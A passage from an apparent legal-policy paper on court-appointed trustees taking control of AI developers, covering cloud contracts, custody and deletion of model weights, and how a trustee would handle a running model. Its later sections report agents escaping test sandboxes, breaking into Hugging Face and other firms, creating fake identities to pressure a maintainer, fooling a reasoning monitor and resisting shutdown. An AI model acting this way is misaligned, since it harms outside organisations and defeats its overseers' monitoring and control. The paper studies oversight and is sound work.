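Anthropic could afford this. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a sale of shares to suppliers, before expenses. The total is $249.5 billion, less whatever it has spent since September. Thirty days of scheduled compute payments would use a little over 2% of that.

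Losing customers could cost more than the halt. If a tenth of revenue never came back, the company would lose about $18 million a day, or $6.7 billion over the following year. A long takeover might also deter investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, expected the company to run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more.

If customers instead kept paying but a badly drafted order barred Anthropic from making any payments for 30 days, the company would keep the $5.8 billion and default on many of its compute contracts. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend service for nonpayment, so Anthropic's revenue would probably stop soon afterwards.

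The defaults might also make much larger sums payable. The remaining minimums under the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total up to $276.2 billion, which is more than the $249.5 billion. Whether the three companies could demand it all at once depends on the contracts, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements in the public filing. A court might award much less, because the providers could sell the capacity to others. But halting payments for a month could conceivably make a solvent developer insolvent, while halting only its revenue is very unlikely to do so. An order that restricted payments would have to let the trustee pay essential suppliers from the first day.

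### Cloud providers as the point of control

If a regulator needed to stop a model quickly, the cloud providers might be more useful than the trustee. They control the machines, have staff on duty at all hours, and have less reason than the developer to resist. Some also hold copies of the weights.

A notice to a provider could require it to stop the machines that run a particular model and to refuse the developer any new capacity. The notice could also forbid it from deleting activity logs or allowing large files to be transferred out. For a trusteeship, the most useful instruction would be to give the trustee the developer's administrator account, which lets a customer start and stop machines, change passwords and decide who has access. The provider could do this without moving any equipment.

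The *FRONTIER Act*'s rule against helping a developer break an emergency order, and the similar English rule for writs of sequestration, would support some of these instructions. Requiring an outsider to take active steps is harder to justify. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The company had done nothing wrong, but the task was easy and the FBI was to pay for it. Cutting off one of a cloud company's largest customers would be a much heavier burden, so a regulator would want a statutory power to order it.

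The providers also have conflicting interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and use its models, but also compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own compute needs first. A provider might protect its investment by delaying compliance with a notice, or it might welcome the notice as a reason to cut off a rival. A notice should therefore specify exactly what the provider must do and by when.

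The statute should also specify who pays for rented compute during a shutdown. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big cloud providers average about $34 billion a year, or $2.8 billion for 30 days. If the government orders the providers to stop service, Anthropic will argue that it owes nothing for a service it did not receive. The providers will answer that they kept the machines ready. Without a rule in the statute, the two sides could be in court for years.

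Cloud providers may not be able to carry out a narrow order by themselves. A provider can see which machines a customer is using and how much data they send, but may not know which model is on them or what it is doing. Switching off all the machines would be simple, but it would also stop the developer's harmless models and perhaps the systems that watch for misuse. A trustee working with the developer's engineers could be more selective about what to shut down.

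Spreading capacity over several suppliers makes a notice less effective. Anthropic has built software that distributes work among different clouds and kinds of chip, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. If a regulator served notice only on Amazon, the company might quickly move the model to Google or Microsoft. The regulator would need a complete list of suppliers in advance and have to serve them all at once. Besides the four in the table, Anthropic's list would include the smaller cloud companies Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave, and the firms that manage its leased data centres. A law could require developers to keep such a list up to date, which would cost them very little.

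### Recognition in other countries

An American notice would not normally bind a foreign company that runs a data centre abroad and does no business in the United States. The trustee would have to ask the local courts for help, as the sequestrators of the miners' union did in Dublin.

Insolvency practitioners have a standard procedure for this. The United States and Great Britain have both adopted the United Nations' 1997 Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency. Under it, a foreign trustee whom a court recognises can get lawsuits halted and, in many cases, gain control of local assets. But the Model Law covers only collective proceedings under a law relating to insolvency, in which a court controls or supervises the debtor's assets to reorganise or liquidate the debtor.

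A safety trusteeship would probably fall outside that definition. In 2009 an American court appointed a receiver over the companies of Allen Stanford, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of a multibillion-dollar fraud. The receiver and the liquidators of Stanford's Antiguan bank asked the English courts for recognition. In *Re Stanford International Bank* (2010), the Court of Appeal recognised the liquidators but refused the receiver, because the American court had appointed him to protect investors and not under insolvency law. A trustee appointed to protect the public from an AI model would be much more like the receiver than the liquidators.

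The developer's solvency would be a further obstacle in England. In *Re Sturgeon Central Asia Balanced Fund* (2020), an English judge ended the recognition of liquidators from Bermuda because the fund they were winding up was solvent. American courts may be more flexible, since one recognised the winding up of a solvent Australian company in *Re Betcorp* (2009).

Changing who runs the company may work better abroad than sending a trustee to claim its property. Courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to decide who can act for it. In 1983 Spain expropriated the shares of the Rumasa business group, which included the sherry company Williams & Humbert. Under new management, Williams & Humbert sued in England to recover trademarks held by a Jersey company belonging to the former owners. The former owners argued that an English court should not help enforce a Spanish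 confiscation. The House of Lords rejected that defence in *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986) because Spain already had the shares and Williams & Humbert was only claiming its own property.

If American law put a trustee in charge of a Delaware company, the trustee could instruct a cloud provider in London or Dublin as the company's lawful representative. The provider would be dealing with the same customer under the same contract, and might not need a court order.

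## Taking control of model weights

A trustee who controls a developer's accounts and cloud contracts can stop a model from running. But if the developer keeps a copy of the weights, it could later run the model elsewhere. To prevent that, the trustee needs a legal right to the weights and a practical way to stop anyone else from using them.

### Which rights protect weights

Developers mainly rely on trade secret law to protect model weights. In both the United Kingdom and the United States, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection ends when the information is no longer secret. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide company had submitted to a regulator. The US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to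 pay compensation for taking it. It also held that disclosing the secret to others destroys that property. If a trustee let a developer's weights leak, the developer would lose the asset permanently and would probably claim compensation.

Copyright covers the code that trains and runs a model, but may not cover the weights. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and a training program sets the weights automatically. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, but it is unclear whether these include weights.

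Contracts add some protection, though only against the people who signed them. A developer can sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality clause, but the clause does not bind a stranger who finds the weights online.

A trustee who took over the developer's estate would acquire all these rights and could sue people who misused the weights, but would have much less control than someone who held the only copy.

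### The English and Scottish position

In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone can possess a database. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber list. After a payment dispute, Your Response claimed a lien, a right to keep someone's property until they pay. According to Slaw's *More Thoughts on Information as Property*, Your Response argued that information technology had created something new between physical property, which a lien can cover, and intangible property, which it cannot. The court disagreed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judges' view was that people can control electronic information but cannot possess it.

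English sequestration relies on possession, which is a problem when the asset is model weights. According to the legal website swarb.co.uk's summary of *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd*, a database is not property that anyone can take "in an execution". The civil rules now treat the writ of sequestration as a writ of execution, so sequestrators could seize a developer's own disks but might have no separate right to the weights on them.

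English courts sometimes avoid the question of ownership. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* gives the example of *Fairstar v Adkins* (2013), in which a shipping company wanted emails from its former chief executive's computer. The Court of Appeal gave the company access because he had been its agent, without deciding whether it owned the emails. A safety statute could similarly require the developer to hand over weights and passwords, whether or not the weights are property.

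The UK Parliament has since removed one obstacle to treating digital things as property. English law traditionally recognised only two kinds of personal property: things a person can possess, such as a gold bar, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. But the Act does not declare that any particular thing is property. The Ministry of Justice's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2024) accept that there are arguments both ways about whether digital files can be property, and leave the question to the courts.

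The courts will probably consider whether weights are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. The government's factsheet *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* (2025) distinguishes crypto-tokens from other data because nobody can duplicate them. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, explains that the Law Commission found rivalrousness useful for separating digital assets from digital files, which cannot be property. EM Law (2026) describes a case in which the court treated stolen virtual gold as property, partly because taking it from an account deprives the victim of its use. Copying weights does not deprive the developer of them, so an English court might well decide that they are only confidential information.

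Scots law is clearer. The Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026* covers only things that an electronic system makes rivalrous by keeping an unchangeable record of transactions. The record must prevent a person who has spent or transferred the asset from doing so again. Weights do not meet this test. A developer could create a crypto-token to represent its model, but transferring the token would not remove any copies of the files. The Act's definition of a digital asset came into force on 1 July 2026, according to its official text, *Meaning of digital asset* (2026).

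The developer's related rights would still count as property in Scotland. SPICe Spotlight's *An Introduction to the Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2025), by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, classes copyright and patents as incorporeal moveable property, or property that is neither physical nor land. If a law extended Scots sequestration to companies, these rights would vest in the trustee.

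### What a model contains

If weights contained copies of other people's work, a trustee might have to compete with the owners of that work. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly on pictures from Getty Images, which licenses photographs. Getty argued that this made the model an "infringing copy", which would be unlawful to import into the United Kingdom or distribute there.

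Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, rejected the argument because the finished weights had never stored any of the pictures, even though training on the pictures had altered the weights. But she accepted that an "article" under copyright law can be intangible, so downloading weights can count as importing an article. A statute can therefore regulate weights without settling whether they are property.

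The decision may be overturned on appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal would hear the case the following year. A Munich court had already reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If English law changed to match, copyright owners might ask a court to order a trustee to hand over or destroy the weights it held, and the trustee could need their permission to distribute the model.

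### The bankruptcy estate in the United States

Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes virtually all the "legal or equitable interests" in property that the debtor has when the case begins. This would cover a developer's trade secrets, copyrights and contractual rights. But bankruptcy does not enlarge those rights, so if a developer is allowed to use a dataset only for research, the same limit applies to its trustee.

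Lawyers are unsure how this applies to AI because there have been hardly any cases. The law firms Morgan Lewis and Baker Donelson both discuss the 2025 bankruptcy of the parent of Builder.ai, a start-up that allegedly exaggerated its use of AI. They agree that the bankruptcy settled little, because the dispute was mostly about fraud.

*AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that adapt a licensed model and companies that only buy access to one. It excludes companies that develop and provide their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Such a company should have a simpler claim to its weights because it did not license them from anyone. But Chafetz and colleagues warn that some data licences restrict the commercial use of whatever the licensee develops with the data, and courts have not yet considered how those restrictions apply to training.

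It is also unclear whether weights are "intellectual property" under the Code. The definition includes trade secrets and copyright works, but only if some other law protects them. Baker Donelson thinks trade secret law is the most likely source of protection. The firm warns that a company in financial trouble may lose that protection if it has cut its security staff.

Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company with a licence to use a bankrupt firm's intellectual property can usually keep its rights even if the trustee rejects the contract. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights would probably qualify. A cloud company with such a licence might therefore be able to keep using a model after the trustee tried to withdraw it. A safety statute would have to exclude this right, at least for dangerous models.

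### Why taking a copy is not enough

Unlike taking a painting, taking a copy of a model's weights does not deprive the owner of them. For a trustee to have exclusive control of the weights, everybody else must lose the ability to use them.

A large developer has many copies of a model's weights. Training programs regularly save unfinished versions called checkpoints. Every group of servers running the model needs its own copy, and engineers make compressed versions that cost less to run. Other copies may be in backups or held by outside testers and cloud companies.

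New copies are also quick to make. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. Limiting outbound traffic makes this much harder. At one megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than 11 days. Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. A trustee could ask the cloud providers to impose such a limit before doing anything else, although it would not stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk.

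To find the existing copies, the trustee could use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a search for matching hashes in the developer's storage would find exact copies. But it would miss any copy that somebody had compressed, encrypted or changed by even a single weight, because the hash would be different.

Encryption could give the trustee much stronger control. Suppose the developer stores its weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key inside a tamper-resistant device. A trustee who takes over the device and cancels everyone else's access makes all the encrypted copies useless to the developer, including backups that nobody has found. This is probably as close as anyone can get to seizing the weights as one would a physical object. It works only if nobody has saved a decrypted copy and the developer set up the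 system before the dispute began. A licensing law could require developers to set it up in advance.

| Step | What the trustee can verify | What depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the copies | Files in known storage, access logs, cloud bills | That there is no other storage and nobody has edited the logs |
| Changing the access keys | That the old keys no longer work | That nobody saved a decrypted copy earlier |
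| Taking custody of backups | That every backup on the list is present and sealed | That the list is complete |
| Securing copies at cloud partners | The provider's own records | That no copy is in an account under another name |
| Proving that no copies remain | Only that searches found none | Almost everything |

The location of the servers also matters. In the Getty case, Stability offered some models for download and ran others as an online service from servers abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable weights entered the United Kingdom. If a service like Stability's had thousands of British users, an English sequestrator might still find no copy of the weights in the country.

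### Making the developer's word worth something

A statute could require senior executives to swear that they have disclosed every copy. How well this deters lying depends on the chance of discovery. If a hidden copy is worth $1 billion to a developer and the chance of discovery is 5%, a fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make hiding the copy unprofitable. If rewards for whistleblowers raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. Prison sentences for executives who lied would deter lying further, because the company could not take that punishment for them.

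A developer could also hide a copy of the weights more easily than it could make money from it. A public service needs many chips and attracts customers, so somebody would probably notice it. A developer that ran the model only for its own research would be harder to detect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, as the first challenge for such a system.

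### Models and people that carry the knowledge away

A developer can preserve much of a model's ability without keeping its weights. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek built the small models from existing Qwen and Llama models, so comparing their weights with R1's would not reveal the connection. An investigator would need the training records, or evidence that the small models' answers resembled R1's unusually closely.

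A takeover order should therefore cover derived models, as orders under the *FRONTIER Act* would in part. The trustee would also need control of the stored outputs, because the developer could use them to train another small model after losing the original.

Employees who leave may also take knowledge with them, such as which data worked, which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run stable. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal explained that English law protects an employer's trade secrets after an employee leaves but lets the employee use general skill and knowledge. Trade secrets would be hard to separate from general skill and knowledge for an engineer who had spent years training models.

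Rebuilding a frontier model from memory would take an enormous amount of compute, so watching for large training runs at cloud providers may be a better safeguard than policing what engineers remember. Such monitoring would not help much against distillation, which takes far less compute.

### Models already published

No trustee can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Smith found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times. A trustee could stop the developer from distributing the model and ask websites to remove it, but the downloaded copies would still work, even on computers with no internet connection.

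Model weights can become public even if the developer didn't intend it. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and copies spread through file-sharing networks.

Recalling a physical product may be difficult, but it can be completed because each unit recovered is one that nobody can use. *Certified Safe* describes how a company shipped 633 crates of a poisonous liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, around the United States in 1937. More than 100 people died, but the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. Recovering one copy of a model's weights, by contrast, does not reduce the number of other copies.

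Taking over a developer that publishes its weights would therefore mainly affect its future models. The trustee could also pay for defences against the model already published, such as tools to detect its misuse.

### Where to keep the weights

Moving weights to a custodian could make theft more likely. Leading developers employ specialists to protect their models from criminals and foreign intelligence services, while a court officer or an accountancy firm probably has nobody comparable. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5% chance of stealing them from a custodian. If both hold a copy and the risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 6.9%, more than three times the risk when only the developer has the weights.

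In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral AI appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak. A trustee could also watermark each custodian's copy, but this would only help identify the source after the weights had escaped.

Custody in place avoids creating another copy of the weights. They stay on the developer's secure systems, but the trustee controls the keys, and nobody can use or move the weights without the trustee's approval. The developer's security staff continue to guard them, but those staff know the systems better than the trustee does, and some may still be loyal to the old management. The trustee would need independent engineers, records that the staff could not alter, and a rule that access requires more than one person's approval.

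In escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it when a specified event occurs. Baker Donelson reports that escrow of model weights triggered by a supplier's insolvency is becoming more popular. It is usually meant to let customers keep using a model if the supplier fails. Escrow would stop a developer from destroying the evidence, but the developer would still have its own copies. The deposit would be safer if it were encrypted and a different organisation held the key, so that the escrow company could not open it alone.

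American trade secret law already has a procedure for holding sensitive files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a federal court, in extraordinary circumstances, order a seizure without warning the other side, to stop a stolen trade secret from spreading. The court must keep the seized material secure and hold a hearing within seven days. Disks must stay disconnected from any network unless both sides agree to connect them, and the court can appoint an expert to find and isolate the secret. Only the owner of a trade secret can apply, so a regulator could not use the Act against the developer that owned the secret. But a safety statute could copy much of the procedure.

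A deleted copy of the weights cannot be stolen, but deletion also destroys evidence and cannot be reversed if a court later decides the regulator was wrong. It also fits poorly with sequestration, because the developer could not get the model back by complying. Custody in place is probably the best starting point, with an encrypted copy for investigators if they cannot examine the weights where they are. Deletion should normally wait for a final decision, unless the weights are at serious risk of being stolen.

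### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The main precedent for deletion comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Since 2019 it has obtained several orders requiring companies to delete algorithms as well as the data used to build them.

| Company | Announced | What the order required it to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | December 2019 | Data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users, and any algorithms or equations derived from the data |
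| Everalbum, a photo storage company | January 2021, final in May | Photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, face data it had created without consent, and facial recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | March 2022 | Data it had collected from children under 13 without parents' permission, and any algorithms derived from the data |
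| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | December 2023 | Customers' images from its facial recognition system, and any algorithms derived from them |

These orders show that an American regulator can have a trained model destroyed, including copies held outside the company's own servers. Rite Aid, for example, also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and algorithms it had given them. But Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, did not contest its case, and the other three companies settled.

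The FTC ordered deletion on the grounds that the companies had obtained or used people's data improperly and should not keep what they had made from it. A developer could train a dangerous model entirely on lawful data, so a safety regulator would need a different legal basis.

Proof of deletion is another weakness. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but the FTC did not take over its computers to check. A company that breaks an FTC order faces a civil penalty of just over $50,000 per violation, which can be charged again for each day the violation continues. A daily penalty of that size is trivial for a developer with revenue of $184 million a day.

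Everalbum's case also shows that deletion may achieve little if the company can build a replacement. By the time of the settlement, it had closed its photo app and become Paravision, which sold facial recognition technology. Paravision said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that used none of the app users' data. The FTC had no reason to object, because its complaint was about the data. But if a model is deleted because of what it can do, its replacement might be just as dangerous.

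## Where the trustee role fails when the model is running

A trustee can lock a house and decide next month what to do with it. Shares and money in a bank account may change in value in the meantime, but they take no actions. A running model, however, keeps answering users and operating other software while the trustee is still finding out what the developer owns.

The trustee also takes over the decisions that running a model requires at all hours, such as whether an overnight alert is serious. Leaving the settings alone is one of these decisions, so whatever the model does from the moment the trustee takes over happens under the trustee's authority.

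Trustees sometimes take over assets that need constant attention, such as a dairy farm. But the herd stays in its field, feeding it harms nobody, and the trustee can hire another farmer who already knows how to look after cows. A trustee for an AI developer would need similar conditions. The asset must stay put, preserving it must be harmless, an outsider must be able to learn to manage it in time, and the trustee must be able to replace the owner's staff. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about all four.

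### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training a research model for internal use. Many copies of the model were working as agents on separate tasks, often without permission to use the internet or contact each other. They found ways to do both through a shared service for installing software. In July, agents did this again during a test of hacking skills and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sold to the public, played a smaller part.

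The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop |
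| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, tightened its security and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

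Stopping the model took a long time, even though OpenAI had built the system and employed the people who ran it. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights. OpenAI stopped the remaining related training two days later. On 29 July, 10 days after the alert, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

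### Other incidents that came to light

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

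In the incident with the most serious impact, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before it disappeared from the public registry. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed.

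Irregular, an outside testing company that other developers also used, had built the exercises in all four cases. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents in September. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, so nobody had to intervene. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests, but Sabin also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models caused similar breaches in Irregular's tests.

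The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests developers' models, faced a different problem because it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in which agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities online to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July.

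### What a newly appointed trustee could have done

If a court had put a trustee in charge of OpenAI on 27 June, the day the on-call staff advised against stopping the test, the trustee could have overruled them. But a trustee who had arrived that morning would have had little reason to, because the staff had traced the alert to a test of hacking skills, where some strange network traffic is normal.

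In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found that somebody had taken over the software service, and agents were back on the internet a day later. A trustee with no stake in the research schedule could have refused to restart until somebody explained what the agents had been doing. Refusing would have required independence rather than technical skill, and might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

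By 20 July the danger was obvious, but the agents' main intrusion had ended a week earlier. The trustee could have made sure that OpenAI kept the evidence and notified the victims, but OpenAI did both without a trustee.

At Anthropic, a trustee would have had nothing to act on before 23 July because nobody knew about the incidents. Even afterwards, the trustee would have had power only over Anthropic's own property. A trustee could have stopped sending Claude to Irregular, but could not have repaired Irregular's test systems, or warned its other customers without first learning who they were.

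### Testing the four assumptions

Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the company's first three incidents. But a running model's effects can spread beyond the developer's computers. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and stored material in an account belonging to another company's customer. In AISI's test, an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. None of this would belong to the developer's estate, and switching off the model would not remove it.

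What one model leaves behind can also help a different model. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. A trustee who had stopped only the model named in the court's order would have missed this.

Preserving an idle asset is harmless, which is why the English writ can simply require sequestrators to keep property in their hands. Preserving a running model means letting it finish whatever it has started. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an agent could still be working long after a trustee took over. Preserving the files and logs is usually enough for evidence, and OpenAI did this when it took the software service offline but kept its storage. This protects the investigation, but it doesn't keep the service running for the customers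 who were paying for it.

An outsider also probably could not learn to manage a model in time. Anthropic had every record and the people who had trained the models, but its first explanation of the incidents was still wrong in an important respect. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. The company said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, but a trustee would have to make the most urgent decisions on the first day.

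The volume of records is part of the difficulty. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review. One person working full time would need about 380 years to review those at five minutes each. Anthropic used Claude instead. A trustee would have to do something similar, and might have to rely on the developer's own model to help investigate the developer.

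The law cannot transfer employees to a trustee, and replacement engineers would not know where everything was. Even OpenAI's own engineers needed another six days to find the checkpoint they had missed. Outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI, but they worked alongside its staff. A trustee would probably also have to work with the developer's staff, even though some of them might be witnesses to the safety breach or responsible for it. For example, the engineer who knows how to stop a test may have advised against stopping it.

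### The first day: stopping everything

Suppose a trustee takes over a developer after a court finds that the company concealed a break-in by one of its agents. The developer sells a model to the public and to businesses that have built it into their own software. Inside the company, a stronger model writes code, runs experiments and helps look for intruders. The trustee can stop all of this, keep it all running, or allow a restricted service.

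Stopping everything is the easiest instruction for a trustee to give. Cloud providers could switch off the machines, and the developer's engineers could close the service to customers. A cooperative developer can close the service quickly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in one evening in June 2026.

The customers would suffer first, though they have done nothing wrong. A clinic might find that its appointment system no longer answers patients. Agents halted partway through a task could cause odder problems. If an agent told to pay 500 invoices stopped after paying 320 but had recorded only the first 310, restarting the task could pay 10 invoices twice. An agent halfway through moving a database might leave some records in the old system, some in the new one and a few in neither.

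A short warning period would reduce this damage. The trustee could refuse new tasks immediately and give existing ones 15 minutes to reach a safe stopping point. But an agent that was attacking another company would get the same 15 minutes, so the trustee would need staff to cut off suspicious tasks at once. The developer would also need to design safe stopping points in advance. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and it is now training models to stop safely. In the January incident, Anthropic's model broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

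A complete stop would turn off the company's models that protect the public as well as those that endanger it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used its own models to search for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. Without such models, investigators would have to review transcripts by hand or with another company's model.

The trustee also could not be sure that everything had stopped. A list of running programs would cover only the machines that somebody had checked. Even control of the developer's administrator account would not be enough, since OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts of their own. In tests, some models have resisted being shut down.

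### Keeping everything running

If the trustee leaves everything running, customers notice no change, and the people most at risk are outsiders whose systems the model might attack, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July.

The existing staff would do nearly all the work, using the same routines as under the old management. This may be reasonable after some safety breaches. If the court had found only a late report about a harmless defect, interrupting the service would do more harm than the breach. Keeping those routines is harder to justify after a concealed break-in, because they failed to prevent it.

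The trustee could not easily check whether the running model was causing harm. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that it was not. The break-ins at Google and Anthropic in spring 2026 went on without any public sign, and even some of the victims did not know about them.

Automatic monitoring would help, but the trustee would need to know which monitors were on and what they could miss. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. When Anthropic tried a set of new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.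 Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

### Running a restricted service

The trustee might offer a restricted service that lets customers ask questions but stops agents from operating external systems. It could also suspend internal research while keeping the models that screen for misuse running. Customers who rely on agents would lose them, and some harmless requests would probably fail too, but a clinic could still use the model to answer patients' questions.

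There is some evidence that restrictions of this kind work. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's users get. Much of a model's safety therefore depends on the software and instructions used with its weights, and a trustee would have to keep those working too.

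The engineers who built the service would have to set up the restrictions, which could take days if the developer had not prepared. They would need to know which customers use which features and which internal programs call the model. A trustee could see from the company's website what it sells, but not how it uses the model internally. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not a product, and only a few OpenAI staff used it.

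The Center for AI Safety reports that in August OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra, a later model it planned to release, if that use did not meet new security standards. OpenAI could do this because it knew its own projects. A trustee would need an up-to-date list of every internal use and the name of a person who could stop each one.

The controls in the AI Kill Switch Act include switching customers to an earlier model, but a trustee should not assume that an older model is safer. In a recreation of the exercise that led to the malicious software package, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Going back a version could therefore have made matters worse. The exercise was artificial and lacked the usual safeguards, and Anthropic is unsure how well the figures predict behaviour elsewhere.

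Above all, the trustee could not verify whether the restrictions held. OpenAI had tested its own barriers, but the agents got through weaknesses that nobody had known about. Even a filter that works as intended lets some dangerous requests through. If users make 10,000 such requests a day and the filter blocks 99%, the model still receives 100.

A restricted service would probably be the best choice in most cases if the developer had prepared and practised it. Without that preparation, a trustee facing a serious danger would have to choose between stopping too much and stopping too little. Stopping hacking tests and experimental agents first would be sensible either way, because few customers depend on them and they caused most of the known incidents in 2026.

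### Plans for regaining control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sets out a framework for responding once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. It covers catastrophic cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. When control can still be regained, the response is to contain the system, then neutralise the threat and recover from the damage. No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, and Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand to prevent such cases.

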